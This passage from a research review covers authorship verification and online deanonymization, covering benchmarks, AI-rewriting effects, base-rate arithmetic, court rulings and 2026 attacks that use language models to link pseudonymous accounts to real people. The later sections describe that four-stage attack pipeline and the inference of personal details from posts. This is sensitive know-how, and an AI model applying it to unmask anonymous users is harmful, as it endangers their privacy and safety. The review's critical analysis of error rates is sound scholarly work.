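| N-grams with logistic regression | 69.5 | 69.4 | 55.8 |
| LUAR embedding | 73.7 | 72.9 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3 with the PromptAV prompt | 76.1 | 84.9 | 58.9 |
| SELMA | 85.8 | 66.1 | 78.5 |

All but SELMA did worst on pairs of an article and a tweet. The n-gram model had learned to rely on marks typical of a genre, such as colons in articles and "#" and "@" in tweets, which differ between an article and a tweet even when the same person wrote both. Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, scored 26 points lower on these mixed pairs than on tweet pairs. With a plainer prompt, its F1 on mixed pairs was 0.06 because it answered "different authors" almost every time.

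SELMA, the researchers' own method, uses a general-purpose embedding model with seven billion parameters. It adds a short instruction to one of the two texts, compares the embeddings by cosine similarity and needs labelled pairs only to set the threshold. Without the instruction, its accuracy on mixed pairs was 64.3%, 14 points lower than with it.

Subject matter may explain much of SELMA's 78.5%. Ma and colleagues report that 97.6% of the test journalists write mainly on one topic, and a cricket reporter probably tweets about cricket. The embedding model was originally designed to find texts with similar content. If the researchers drew the different-author pairs at random, about two-thirds of those pairs also joined journalists from different newspapers, and so usually from different countries.

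Ma and colleagues tested the effect of topic within a genre, using 75 journalists who covered global politics. Prompted Llama's accuracy on tweet pairs fell from 84.9% to 65.9% when all the tweets were about global politics. The n-gram model's accuracy fell from 69.4% to 52.2%, barely better than guessing. They did not repeat this test on pairs of an article and a tweet, so nobody knows how much of the cross-genre accuracy would remain if the topic were held constant.

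Naming the writer was even harder. Given 30 known articles from each of the 500 journalists, the best method matched a new article to the right journalist 61.4% of the time, but a tweet only 18.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

In 2026 Kiefer and colleagues ran their AVShift methods on the same benchmark, CrossNews. A fine-tuned Gemma raised the best F1 from 0.79 to 0.90 on tweet pairs and from 0.80 to 0.87 on mixed pairs. On article pairs, the multilingual embedding scored 0.88, slightly above SELMA's 0.86. All scores were higher than on AVShift, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute this to language. Topic may also help more on CrossNews than on the fan fiction site, where one person's forum post and story may have nothing in common.

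### Years between two texts

To measure the effect of time, Kiefer and colleagues sorted AVShift pairs by the gap between the two texts' dates, in ten steps from under a year to between nine and ten years. They applied the same gap to same-author and different-author pairs, so a verifier couldn't tell them apart by general changes in the language. Both texts in a pair had the same genre, and within each genre every step had the same number of pairs, from 446 for reviews to 4,466 for stories.

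F1 on reviews fell from 0.90 for texts less than a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. On stories and forum posts, where scores started lower and had less room to drop, it fell by about 0.08. Scores declined steadily as the gap grew, and a large part of the drop came right after the first year. If these pairs are balanced like the rest of the corpus, the review verifier was barely above the floor after a decade.

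Style drift is only one possible reason accuracy falls as the time between texts grows. People's interests change, so two reviews a person writes in the same month are more likely to discuss the same fictional world than two from 2012 and 2021. A verifier that partly relies on subject will therefore lose accuracy even when the writer's style hasn't changed. The set of writers also differs between time gaps, because only people who stayed on the site for nine years can supply the longest ones. Many fan fiction writers start young, and a teenager's prose may change more in ten years than a 50-year-old's.

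The researchers also drew these pairs from all of each genre's authors, not only those held back from training. The model had therefore probably seen some of these authors in training, which would make the scores too high. The effect on the slope is hard to predict, because a model that had memorised particular pairs would gain most at whichever gaps were common in training.

Other evidence still makes real drift likely. Using English data from other sites, Yadav and colleagues found that authors moved away from their earlier style in most of the settings they studied. Kiefer and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Florian Cafiero and colleagues, in which attribution of six French novelists' books could get worse as the years between the books grew. Kiefer and colleagues advise treating verification as reliable only for texts written within a fairly short time of each other, unless someone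 adapts the model. Old posts are therefore probably weaker evidence of an anonymous writer's identity than recent ones, although the AVShift results don't show what happens when an investigator has hundreds of old posts.

### Writing with AI assistance

If people polish their writing with AI tools, it may lose the habits that verifiers depend on. Kiefer and colleagues looked for this effect by dividing AVShift into four periods: 2004–2010, 2011–2016, 2017–2022 and 2023–2025. They trained on three periods and tested on the fourth, using the same number of pairs each time and pairing only texts written at most three years apart.

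Verification F1 did not drop consistently in the AI period. For forum posts, F1 was highest in 2023–2025 (0.74). For stories, it was highest in 2004–2010 (0.75) and lowest in 2017–2022 (0.70), mostly before ChatGPT was released.

Kiefer and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that AI assistance is harmless. Nobody labelled which texts involved AI, and the researchers point to work suggesting that fan fiction communities are wary of it, so the corpus may contain little AI-assisted text. The test also had little room to show a decline, since most of the scores they discuss were less than 0.1 above the floor. Both texts in each test pair came from the same period, so the test doesn't cover cases where an anonymous writer's new, AI-assisted text is compared with an older one written without AI.

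Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues measured the effect of AI rewriting directly in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026). They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release, using neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". They scored each text for complexity by averaging five measures, including vocabulary variety and the distance between grammatically linked words. Then they compared how much the scores varied from text to text before and after rewriting.

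The reported reduction in variance was 21–50%. In the main results, which cover two of the twelve instructions, variance fell in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and source. It rose by 23% when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. The texts mostly kept their meaning, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95.

Lower variance doesn't necessarily make authors harder to tell apart. Under the stability formula, the difficulty depends on how much each author's writing varies relative to how much authors differ from one another. If a writing assistant halved both, a verifier with an adjusted threshold would do as well as before. Sourati and colleagues measured the spread across all texts without separating these two parts, and they used five measures of complexity, while a verifier may use thousands of features.

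In their second experiment, which is closer to the question, they trained classifiers to predict authors' traits, such as age group, personality and political party, and then applied them to rewritten texts. F1 fell by about 0.06 on average but stayed above chance. So rewriting removes only some of the personal signal, at least for broad traits that thousands of people share.

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, found a much larger loss for individual authors. They trained attribution models on people's original texts from three collections that predate generative AI. They then tested the models on held-back texts before and after an assistant, a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, rewrote those texts for clarity and professionalism. The table shows how often the models named the right author.

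| Texts | Authors | Counted features, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.0% → 42.5% | 81.5% → 15.0% |
| Enron emails | 20 | 93.8% → 65.1% | 71.3% → 18.8% |
| Reuters news | 25 | 91.0% → 81.0% | 71.0% → 70.0% |

After the texts were rewritten, LUAR lost most of its accuracy on blogs and emails but almost none on news. Each Reuters journalist covers a fixed subject, which rewriting leaves intact, so LUAR could probably still tell the journalists apart by subject. In a separate test, attribution from function words got much worse on the news articles, so rewriting had removed style there too.

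Light editing lowered accuracy much less than heavy rewriting. Correcting only grammar and spelling lowered the counted-features model's accuracy on the blogs by 5 points, while heavy rewriting lowered it by 38.5. An ordinary grammar checker lowered LUAR's accuracy by 15 points, and heavy rewriting lowered it by 66.5. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice did little to help LUAR. Larger commercial models had similar effects. GPT-4o-mini lowered LUAR's accuracy on blogs by 58.5 points and Gemini Flash by 60.5, but all of these assistants are weaker than those of late 2026.

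More text from the same person didn't restore the accuracy lost to rewriting. LUAR identified all 20 bloggers from eight original messages each, but with rewritten messages its accuracy levelled off at about 50%, however many it had. That is still ten times the rate of guessing, so rewriting a blog does not make it anonymous.

Malik and Awan tested attribution rather than verification. In their experiment the known texts were original and only the questioned text had changed, which would lead a verifier to miss true matches. By contrast, according to Kiefer and colleagues, a 2024 study by Aquia Richburg, Calvin Bao and Marine Carpuat suggests that AI assistance can make different authors' texts more alike and so produce more false matches. The two results are compatible, since the type of error should depend on whether the assistant worked on one text of the pair or on both. False matches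 would become more common as more people use the same few assistants.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A more direct test of how AI assistants affect verification would control the AI use and score verifiers on pairs. AVShift has suitable texts, because hardly anyone could have used an AI assistant to write a post before late 2022. Researchers could take pairs of these older texts by authors the verifier hasn't seen and test each pair in four versions: with neither text rewritten, with one rewritten, with both rewritten by the same assistant, and with both rewritten by different assistants. The assistants would rewrite each text once lightly, to correct grammar, and once heavily, to change the wording.

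The threshold should stay where it was set using the unassisted pairs, since an investigator would not know which texts an assistant had changed. The researchers should report the false positive rate and the share of missed matches separately, because F1 could stay the same while false matches replaced missed ones. The different-author pairs should share a topic, or subject matter could hide the loss of style, as it did on the Reuters articles.

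A second round could train the verifier on rewritten pairs. If its accuracy recovered, the writer's habits would still be in the text, and today's verifiers would be relying on the wrong ones. Deliberate disguise and imitation need their own tests, since people who want to hide can choose their instructions to a writing assistant and check the result.

An experiment that uses AI to rewrite every text once would not show how much AI has already changed the texts that investigators collect, because people accept some suggestions, reject others and edit the rest. Measuring the change would require volunteers to let researchers record their drafts, the assistant's suggestions and the versions they posted.

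## What a match is worth when there are many possible authors

Precision measured on a balanced test doesn't carry over to a search, where true matches are far rarer. When an investigator compares an anonymous post with every account on a website, even a very accurate verifier produces mostly false matches.

### One true match among thousands

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of same-author pairs and wrongly accepts 5% of different-author pairs. When half the pairs share an author, it is right 92.5% of the time, better than the 73% to 85% that the best models reached on texts grouped by user account. Given 1,000 pairs of each kind, it accepts 900 same-author pairs and 50 different-author pairs, so its precision, the share of its matches that are correct, is about 95%.

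Suppose the investigator compares one anonymous post with 10,000 accounts, exactly one of which belongs to the writer. The verifier has a 90% chance of accepting that account, but it also accepts about 5% of the other 9,999, or about 500 false matches. The chance that any given match is right is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 500), or about 0.2%.

| Accounts searched | Expected false alarms | Chance that a match is right | False positive rate needed for even odds |
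|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 67% | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 15% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.8% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.009% |

The verifier is still useful as a filter, since it cuts 10,000 accounts to about 500 and usually keeps the right one. But an investigator who picked one of those 500 and accused its owner would almost certainly be wrong.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms. But for a match from a pool of 10,000 possible authors to have even odds of being correct, the verifier could accept only about one in 11,000 different-author pairs while still finding 90% of true matches. Most benchmarks are too small to show whether a verifier can do this. With 5,000 different-author pairs, that false positive rate, about 0.009%, would produce fewer than one false match on average.

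### Evidence from several texts

An anonymous writer often leaves more than one text, and each can add evidence. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence by dividing its probability if one person wrote both texts by its probability if two people did. For the verifier above, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

Bayes' rule then updates the odds. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) gives it in the form that forensic scientists use:

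posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With 10,000 accounts and no other evidence, the prior odds for any one account are 1 to 9,999. If the investigator compares each of four anonymous texts by the same writer with a different text from the account, and the four results are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply.

| Texts that match | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the account is the writer's |
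|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 324 | 3% |
| 3 | 5,832 | 37% |
| 4 | 104,976 | 91% |

Non-matches are evidence too. A non-match has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so three matches and one non-match give a probability of only 6%. An investigator who left out the non-match would report 37%. A weaker verifier needs many more texts. If it is right on 85% of same-author pairs and 85% of different-author pairs, a match has a likelihood ratio of 5.7, and four independent matches give a probability of only 9%.

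The 91% assumes that matches on two texts by the same person are independent, which they aren't. Some strangers write like the anonymous author. They may share a first language, a profession or a habit of using semicolons, and these traits affect everything they write. A stranger whose first text matches is therefore more likely than other strangers to match on the second.

Suppose instead that 1% of the wrong accounts, about 100 people, write so much like the anonymous author that the verifier accepts their texts 90% of the time. If it accepts everyone else's texts 4.1% of the time, its overall false positive rate is still 5%, so a benchmark of single pairs would show no difference. About 66 of the 100 lookalikes would match all four times, and the real author would have a 66% chance of doing so. The probability that an account with four matches is the right one is then about 1% instead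 of 91%. Further texts don't help, because the lookalikes pass each new test as often as the author does.

Texts can also share accidental features. If all four anonymous posts concern one hobby, the same vocabulary counts four times in favor of anyone with that hobby. If the investigator has only one anonymous post and compares it with four texts from an account, any oddity in that post affects all four results. It is safer to treat the texts as one bundle and measure how often a bundle by a different author matches, as LUAR's developers did when they compared 16 texts at a time.

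### When the writer may not be in the pool

These examples assume that the writer owns one of the accounts, which an investigator usually doesn't know. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to link pseudonymous accounts, derives a formula for precision that allows for the possibility that the writer owns none of the candidate accounts.

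Their unit is a search, not a pair. The attacker takes one anonymous profile, looks through the whole pool of candidates, and either names one or declines to answer. Out of all the profiles searched, M have a true match in the pool and N don't. The share with a match is π = M / (M + N). Three rates describe the attacker:

- TPR, the true positive rate or recall, is the share of the M matchable profiles for which the attacker names the right candidate.
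- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of the M matchable profiles for which the attacker names a wrong candidate.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of the N unmatchable profiles for which the attacker names anyone at all.

The attacker makes M × TPR right guesses and M × FMR + N × FPIR wrong ones. Precision is therefore M × TPR / (M × TPR + M × FMR + N × FPIR). Dividing every term by M + N turns M into π and N into 1 − π:

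Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

None of the three rates depends on π, so a researcher can measure them once and then use the formula to calculate precision for any share of matchable profiles. For example, an attacker might have a TPR of 60%, an FMR of 5% and an FPIR of 5%.

| Share of profiles with a match (π) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 10% | 55% |
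| 1% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% |

The attacker is equally skilled in every row. When true matches are rare, almost all errors are false matches made when the writer isn't among the candidates (measured by FPIR), so an attacker who wants to be right must be able to recognize those cases.

A verifier with a low error rate on pairs can still have a high false positive identification rate (FPIR), the probability that a search of accounts that don't include the writer's returns at least one false match. If the verifier wrongly accepts a fraction f of different-author pairs and its errors are independent, the FPIR for K accounts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f at 0.009% and 10,000 accounts, that is 59%. An FPIR of 1% with the same number of accounts would require f to be about one in a million.

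Lermen and colleagues calculate that their attack would still find at least 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one profile in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, the attack could make at most one wrong guess in about a million searches at that π, but the researchers had only about 5,000 unmatchable profiles. A single wrong guess among those would have made 90% precision impossible, so the estimate must come from a threshold at which the attack made none.

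Zero errors in 5,000 searches is a good result, but it doesn't establish an error rate of one in a million. An attack that errs once in 10,000 searches would make no errors in 5,000 about 60% of the time, and its precision at that π would be about 8%, not 90%. I would therefore treat the 9% figure as untested. The researchers call their broader claim, that attacks can still find identifiable users when almost nobody is identifiable, a conjecture.

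They also argue that false positive rates measured on their test users should hold for real targets, even if recall doesn't, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often on an ordinary profile. That is plausible for a similar mix of people, but a pool of colleagues or of users of one specialist forum contains more people who resemble each other and should produce more wrong guesses.

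### J. K. Rowling and Robert Galbraith

The best-known success of authorship analysis began with a short list of possible authors. In July 2013 the *Sunday Times* revealed that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. Patrick Juola, a computer scientist, analysed the book for the newspaper and described his analysis in a guest post on a linguistics blog (Juola, in *Rowling and "Galbraith"*).

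The newspaper had already received an anonymous tip on Twitter that named Rowling. Juola asked for an undisputed novel by Rowling and comparable books by other authors, and received *The Casual Vacancy* and one novel each by Val McDermid, P. D. James and Ruth Rendell. He split *The Cuckoo's Calling* into 11 sections and recorded which of the four novels each section most resembled on each of four features.

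| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Character 4-grams | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The results were mixed. Character 4-grams, which Juola describes as very accurate, pointed to McDermid, but only Rowling came first or second on every feature. Juola concluded only that she was probably the most likely of the four. The newspaper then asked Rowling's agent and had confirmation within a day that Rowling was the author.

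Juola gave what he called crude statistics for this result. A random author has an even chance of being in the more similar half of the four candidates on any one feature, and so a one in 16 chance on all four features. If the true author would certainly pass, the likelihood ratio is 16. If an editor had thought the tip as likely true as false, the result would have raised the probability that it was true from 50% to 94%. Without the tip, and with 10,000 novelists as possible authors, the probability that the named author wrote the book would have been about 0.2%, and roughly 625 other novelists would have passed the same test.

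The figure of 16 is uncertain because it assumes that the four features are independent. Juola admits to setting that question aside, and all four come from the same pair of books. If they always agreed, the ratio would be 2. On the other hand, the newspaper chose comparison authors who resembled Rowling in gender, dialect, genre and period. A novelist picked at random would probably pass less often, which would raise the ratio.

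The tip contributed more than the software to identifying Rowling. *The Authorship Algorithm* (Brendan James, 2013) quotes Juola as saying that the tipster, not his computer, violated Rowling's privacy, and that nobody could feasibly check every potential author. That was a fair description of his software in 2013. Computing power is no longer the obstacle, but a search of all novelists would still produce false matches.

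### The Hacker News tool

In November 2022, a user of the technology forum Hacker News published a website where visitors could enter any username and search everyone on the forum for the most similar writing styles, according to the announcement (costco, 2022, *Show HN*). The tool counted the most common words, short phrases and character sequences in each user's comments and compared users by cosine similarity.

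The tool listed 20 names for every user, whether or not that person had another account. Even if one user in ten had exactly one other account, and the tool always found it, only one in 200 listed names would be right. costco told confused visitors that the results were "by themselves not indicative of having an alternative account", and that there was no way to know who had one.

There was no list of users' real second accounts to check the results against, so the evidence of accuracy is informal. costco tested the tool and reported that a list of 20 names was only marginally more accurate than a list of 10. The announcement also says that the tool found acquaintances' abandoned accounts, which costco checked by asking around. Most of the other evidence comes from users who looked themselves up, some of whom confirmed matches. One said that the tool found all of about ten old accounts, along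 with many false positives. Another had four accounts, and a search for any of them returned the other three in second, third and fourth place.

Others said they had no second account but still got long lists. One reported 20 names with scores above 0.6, 19 of them in bold, which meant that the two users appeared on each other's lists. Another commenter guessed that about 30% of the bold names were right. The old accounts that users recognised as their own scored from about 0.3 to 0.8, while strangers scored as high as 0.6 or 0.7, so no threshold could separate the two groups. These reports are also a biased sample, because anyone with a secret account has a reason to deny it or stay silent.

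Several of the false matches were between people who really were alike. A Russian user found that the closest matches seemed to be Russian or Slavic. A user interested in mathematics matched another mathematician, and someone else matched a person with whom they had recently traded quotations in an argument. More comments from such people would not have separated them, so evidence from several texts is misleading in these cases.

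A programmer known as antirez later rebuilt the tool with the 350 most common words, after finding that a list of 10,000 mostly matched people who discussed the same subjects. To test it, he split each test user's comments between two invented accounts and searched for one with the other, a method he credits to the original tool's author. For most of the users he tried, the tool found the other account, often in first place. This shows that the tool can find a true match when one exists, but not how often a listed name is wrong, and antirez warns that most listed accounts belong to other people with a similar style.

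jefftk (2023), in *Linking Alt Accounts*, writes that the original tool identified many second accounts, and reports trying the same approach on two other forums. Both claims are compatible with a low precision. A tool that lists 20 names for everyone can expose many people and still be wrong about nearly every name it lists.

### How forensic linguists report a match

Forensic scientists use likelihood ratios to divide the work between the expert and the court. The expert estimates how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and the judge or jury sets the prior odds based on everything else in the case. The expert shouldn't state the probability that the suspect wrote the text, because it depends on the prior odds.

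Likelihood ratios are well established for DNA but newer in text comparison, according to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026). In a typical case, the prosecution's hypothesis is that the candidate wrote the disputed document, and the defence's is that someone else did, which leaves open who that might be. A writing habit found in both texts that is rare among all English speakers may be common in the candidate's office, so the ratio depends on the group from which the expert draws the comparison texts.

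Most verifiers return a similarity score, which is not a likelihood ratio. To convert the score, a step called calibration, the expert runs the verifier on many pairs with known answers and fits a line, y = α + βx, where x is the raw score and y is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a raw score, taken as a likelihood ratio, would mean that a match is 1,000 times as probable if the texts share an author, but scores like it are only 50 times as common among same-author pairs as among different-author pairs. Calibration should lower the reported ratio to about 50.

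The standard check is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A ratio of 18 carries a penalty of only 0.08 when the texts share an author, but 4.2 when they don't. Lower scores are better, and a system that always reports a ratio of 1, which gives the court no information, scores exactly 1. The verifier from the first example scores 0.38. If it gave the same yes and no answers but exaggerated the ratios to 1,000 and 1/1,000, its score would worsen to 0.75, while its AUC and accuracy would stay the same.

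Calibration is hard to do well for texts. The known pairs should resemble the case, but few comparable texts may exist if the disputed document is, say, a threatening letter. To build the different-author pairs, experts must also choose whether to pair texts by random people with the disputed text or with the suspect's known writing, and this choice can change the ratio. Barlow and colleagues note that research offers little guidance on which is better for authorship, so an opposing expert can challenge the choice.

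A method that counts every repeated phrase as new evidence can also overstate the strength of the evidence from long or repetitive texts. This is the same independence problem, but within a single text. Barlow and colleagues propose two corrections, which they apply to LambdaG, a verifier that hides content words and compares the disputed text with reference texts by other people. One adjusts the score for text length, and the other for how much of the text is unique.

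Both corrections are meant to replace calibration on labelled text pairs collected for each case. On 15 collections, ranging from text messages to academic papers, the better correction beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests. In 57% of the tests it lost, it came within 5% of ordinary calibration. It performs slightly worse on average, but the expert doesn't have to collect labelled pairs. The method still needs a suitable set of reference texts.

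### Two rulings in US courts

US courts have not settled how to treat expert testimony on authorship, as the title of Dundon's survey, *'A Shifting Precipice of Unsettled Law'?*, suggests. Federal judges consider, among other things, whether a method has a known error rate, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether standards control its use.

In 2010 Judge Clark Waddoups ruled on a question of pure verification in *United States v. Zajac*, a case about a 2006 pipe bomb explosion in Salt Lake City. James Fitzgerald, a former FBI analyst, had compared three one-page letters about bombings in three cities. Without trying to name the writer, he concluded that one person had written all three "with a likelihood bordering on certainty", the top grade on his scale.

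One of his main clues was that two letters used an asterisk to mark a footnote. In an FBI database of more than 2,500 threatening communications, he had found only two others that did. A rate of two in 2,500 could give the shared asterisk a likelihood ratio of up to 1,250, but only if the database resembles the writing of the people who could have sent the letters. Waddoups found no evidence of how the FBI had chosen the database's contents, and no basis for treating it as a sample of ordinary usage.

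The defence called William Eggington, a linguistics professor, who objected that Fitzgerald had listed similarities but left out differences, such as one letter's use of "we" where the other two used "I". Eggington also said that Fitzgerald should not have known the background of the case. Before his analysis, Fitzgerald had learned that investigators had identified a fingerprint on the bomb materials as the defendant's. If that knowledge influenced his opinion, the jury would have counted the fingerprint twice.

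Waddoups excluded all testimony about the letter with the weakest similarities to the others. He let Fitzgerald show the jury the similarities between the remaining two, which shared seven phrases, but did not let him say that one person had written both. Fitzgerald had pointed to nothing in his experience that supported such a conclusion from so few documents, or from any number of documents.

Ten years earlier, in *United States v. Van Wyk*, Bassler (2000) had limited Fitzgerald's testimony in the same way. The government wanted Fitzgerald to say that the defendant had written a set of threatening letters. Bassler barred that conclusion, noting that the field had no known error rate and no recognised standard. He also barred Fitzgerald from relying on the defendant's history, since that amounted to arguing that Van Wyk was the author because he was the aggressor.

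Both judges dealt with one man's reading of a few letters, not with software. A modern verifier has a measured error rate, which answers one of their objections if the rate was measured on texts and people like those in the case. Their compromise has a weakness, because jurors who see a list of similarities also need to know how common each one is, and in both cases that information came mainly from the expert's own experience.

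## Experiments that link accounts to people

Investigators in both court cases already had a suspect, but someone trying to unmask an anonymous account often has to search the internet for one. Early experiments with this kind of search compared writing styles, but the strongest attacks of 2026 mostly compare what people reveal about their lives.

### Searching 100,000 blogs by style

Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested whether style alone could pick out one blogger among 100,000. Earlier work on style had distinguished about 300 authors, according to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Narayanan's blog post about the study. The researchers removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous and had a program rank all the blogs as possible sources. The program used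 about 1,200 features that reveal little about topic, such as the frequencies of function words and uppercase words.

The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with once in 100,000 for a random guess. The right blog was among its first 20 guesses 35% of the time. When the researchers let the program decline to answer, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only about 10% of the authors.

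People who write anonymously often write about something other than their usual subjects. To imitate this, the researchers found about 2,000 pairs of blogs whose owners had listed both on a Google profile, and used one blog to search for the other. The model's first guess was right about 12% of the time. When the model could decline to guess, precision rose above 50% and recall halved to about 6%. Every anonymous text had a match in the pool, which raises precision.

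Narayanan expected investigators to use the method to make a shortlist of possible authors, then narrow it with other clues, such as the writer's topics or city. Language models can now use such clues to narrow the list.

### Reading personal details from posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether language models can infer personal details that a writer never states. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where this unusual traffic manoeuvre is common.

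The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. Where the comments allowed it, they labelled each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, including 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. One of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the 1,066 labels. The researchers estimate that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

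The 85.5% measures agreement with labels the researchers assigned by reading the comments carefully, with help from forum names and search engines, rather than with verified facts about the writers. The researchers also took the comments from forums where people tend to disclose personal details, so a typical account may reveal less.

Staab and colleagues did not identify anyone, but a few personal details can narrow a population quickly. In a pool of 89,000 accounts, a trait shared by one person in 50 leaves 1,780 candidates. A second such trait leaves about 36, and a third leaves, on average, fewer than one person besides the writer. This holds only if the traits are independent. Real traits often go together, such as living in a mining town and working as a mining engineer, so an attacker usually needs more of them.

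### The four stages of the 2026 attack

In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues combined this kind of inference with a search. Their attack takes an anonymous profile and a large pool of candidates, and has four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as a city, a job or a hobby.
2. Search: a program compares embeddings of the summaries and shortlists the candidates closest to the target. These embeddings represent meaning, not style.
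3. Reason: a language model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely candidate. In two of the three main experiments, a stronger model then checks that one pair.
4. Calibrate: the attack estimates how reliable each proposed match is and drops the doubtful ones.

The stronger model's check is a form of pairwise verification based on content. In an invented example from the paper, the model matches two film reviews because both praise the same actor, the same rooftop scene and its neon lighting, a combination unlikely to occur by chance.

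The attack relies mainly on what people say rather than how they write, whereas designers of authorship verifiers try to keep shared topics from affecting the verdict. In one of the Reddit experiments, the summaries leave out tone and swearing, which the researchers considered too common to be useful. Someone who disguised their style perfectly could still give themselves away by mentioning their town, profession and pet snakes.

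The researchers suggest combining style with content but didn't test it. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) let a language model use both. They split a large set of texts into small groups and ask the model which text in each group is most likely by the author of a given text. The chosen texts go through to further rounds. On anonymised reviews, the method found texts by the same author in pools of tens of thousands, with accuracy well above chance.

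### Linking LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts

The first of the three experiments simulates an attacker who knows a person's name and wants to find their Hacker News account. The researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles that their owners had linked to from Hacker News. They used a language model to remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News data, then tested whether the attack could find each person's account among about 89,000.

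At 99% precision, the full system found 45.1% of the accounts. The search stage alone found 4.4%, so nearly all of this recall depended on a language model reading the candidates. Giving the checking model more time to reason raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%.

The researchers compared the attack with a classical method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used in 2008 on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. The adapted version lists each person's attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and scores two people as follows:

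similarity = total weight of the attributes both have / total weight of the attributes either has

An attribute's weight is 1 / log(1 + c), where c is the number of users who have it. An attribute shared by three users therefore counts about five times as much as one shared by 1,000. The method's first guess was right for 5.1% of people, and its recall at 99% precision was 0.1%, or one person in 987.

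The classical method was at a disadvantage here because it was designed for tables of ratings, not free text. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared it with language-model agents on the Netflix ratings. In the setting with the sparsest data, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities and the classical method 56.0%. The agents therefore also did better on the kind of data the classical method was designed for, but by a much smaller margin than on free text.

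The 45.1% recall is also less certain than it looks. At 99% precision, the attack can make only about four mistakes in 450 matches, so one more confident mistake could greatly reduce recall. In a separate analysis of pool size, the paper reports 33.0% recall at the same precision with the same 89,000 candidates. The two analyses agree much better at 90% precision, with recall of 54.2% and 55.2%.

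### Reconnecting split Reddit accounts

Few people publicly link their accounts, so the researchers also made pairs by splitting single Reddit accounts in two. For one test they divided each user's comments into an earlier and a later part, leaving out a year in between so that users wouldn't be discussing the same events in both. They then tried to match the earlier parts of 5,000 accounts to their later parts in a pool of 10,000, half of which belonged to other people.

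Another test used people's comments in Reddit's main film forum to search for the same people's comments in five smaller film forums. The summaries contained only film reviews, and the two halves of an account had 2.5 films in common on average.

| Search | People searched for | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
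| Earlier to later part of a Reddit account | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| Main film forum to smaller film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Recall in the film test was much higher for people who had revealed more. At 90% precision, the attack found 3.1% of the people with one film in common between the two halves and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Discussing even a narrow subject like film often enough can make a person identifiable.

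The 67.3% figure applies to heavy users whom an attacker targets in bulk. Each account had at least 200 comments over at least three years, with at least 100 in each part. The calibration stage also ranked all the proposed matches against one another in a tournament, which requires a large batch of targets. Without the tournament, recall at 90% precision was 47.8%, which is a better estimate for an attacker looking for one person.

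### Larger pools and rarer matches

Recall drops as the pool grows, because more strangers resemble the target. The researchers measured this on the LinkedIn task with pools of up to 89,000 accounts and extrapolated the trend to larger pools. The table gives recall at 90% precision.

| Candidates | Full attack | Search stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
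| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

The extrapolations for the full attack follow a straight line fitted to the measurements:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers recall by about nine percentage points. Extrapolating the same way gives about 35% recall for a million candidates in the test with earlier and later Reddit comments. The researchers call that extrapolation coarse and advise reading it with large margins of error.

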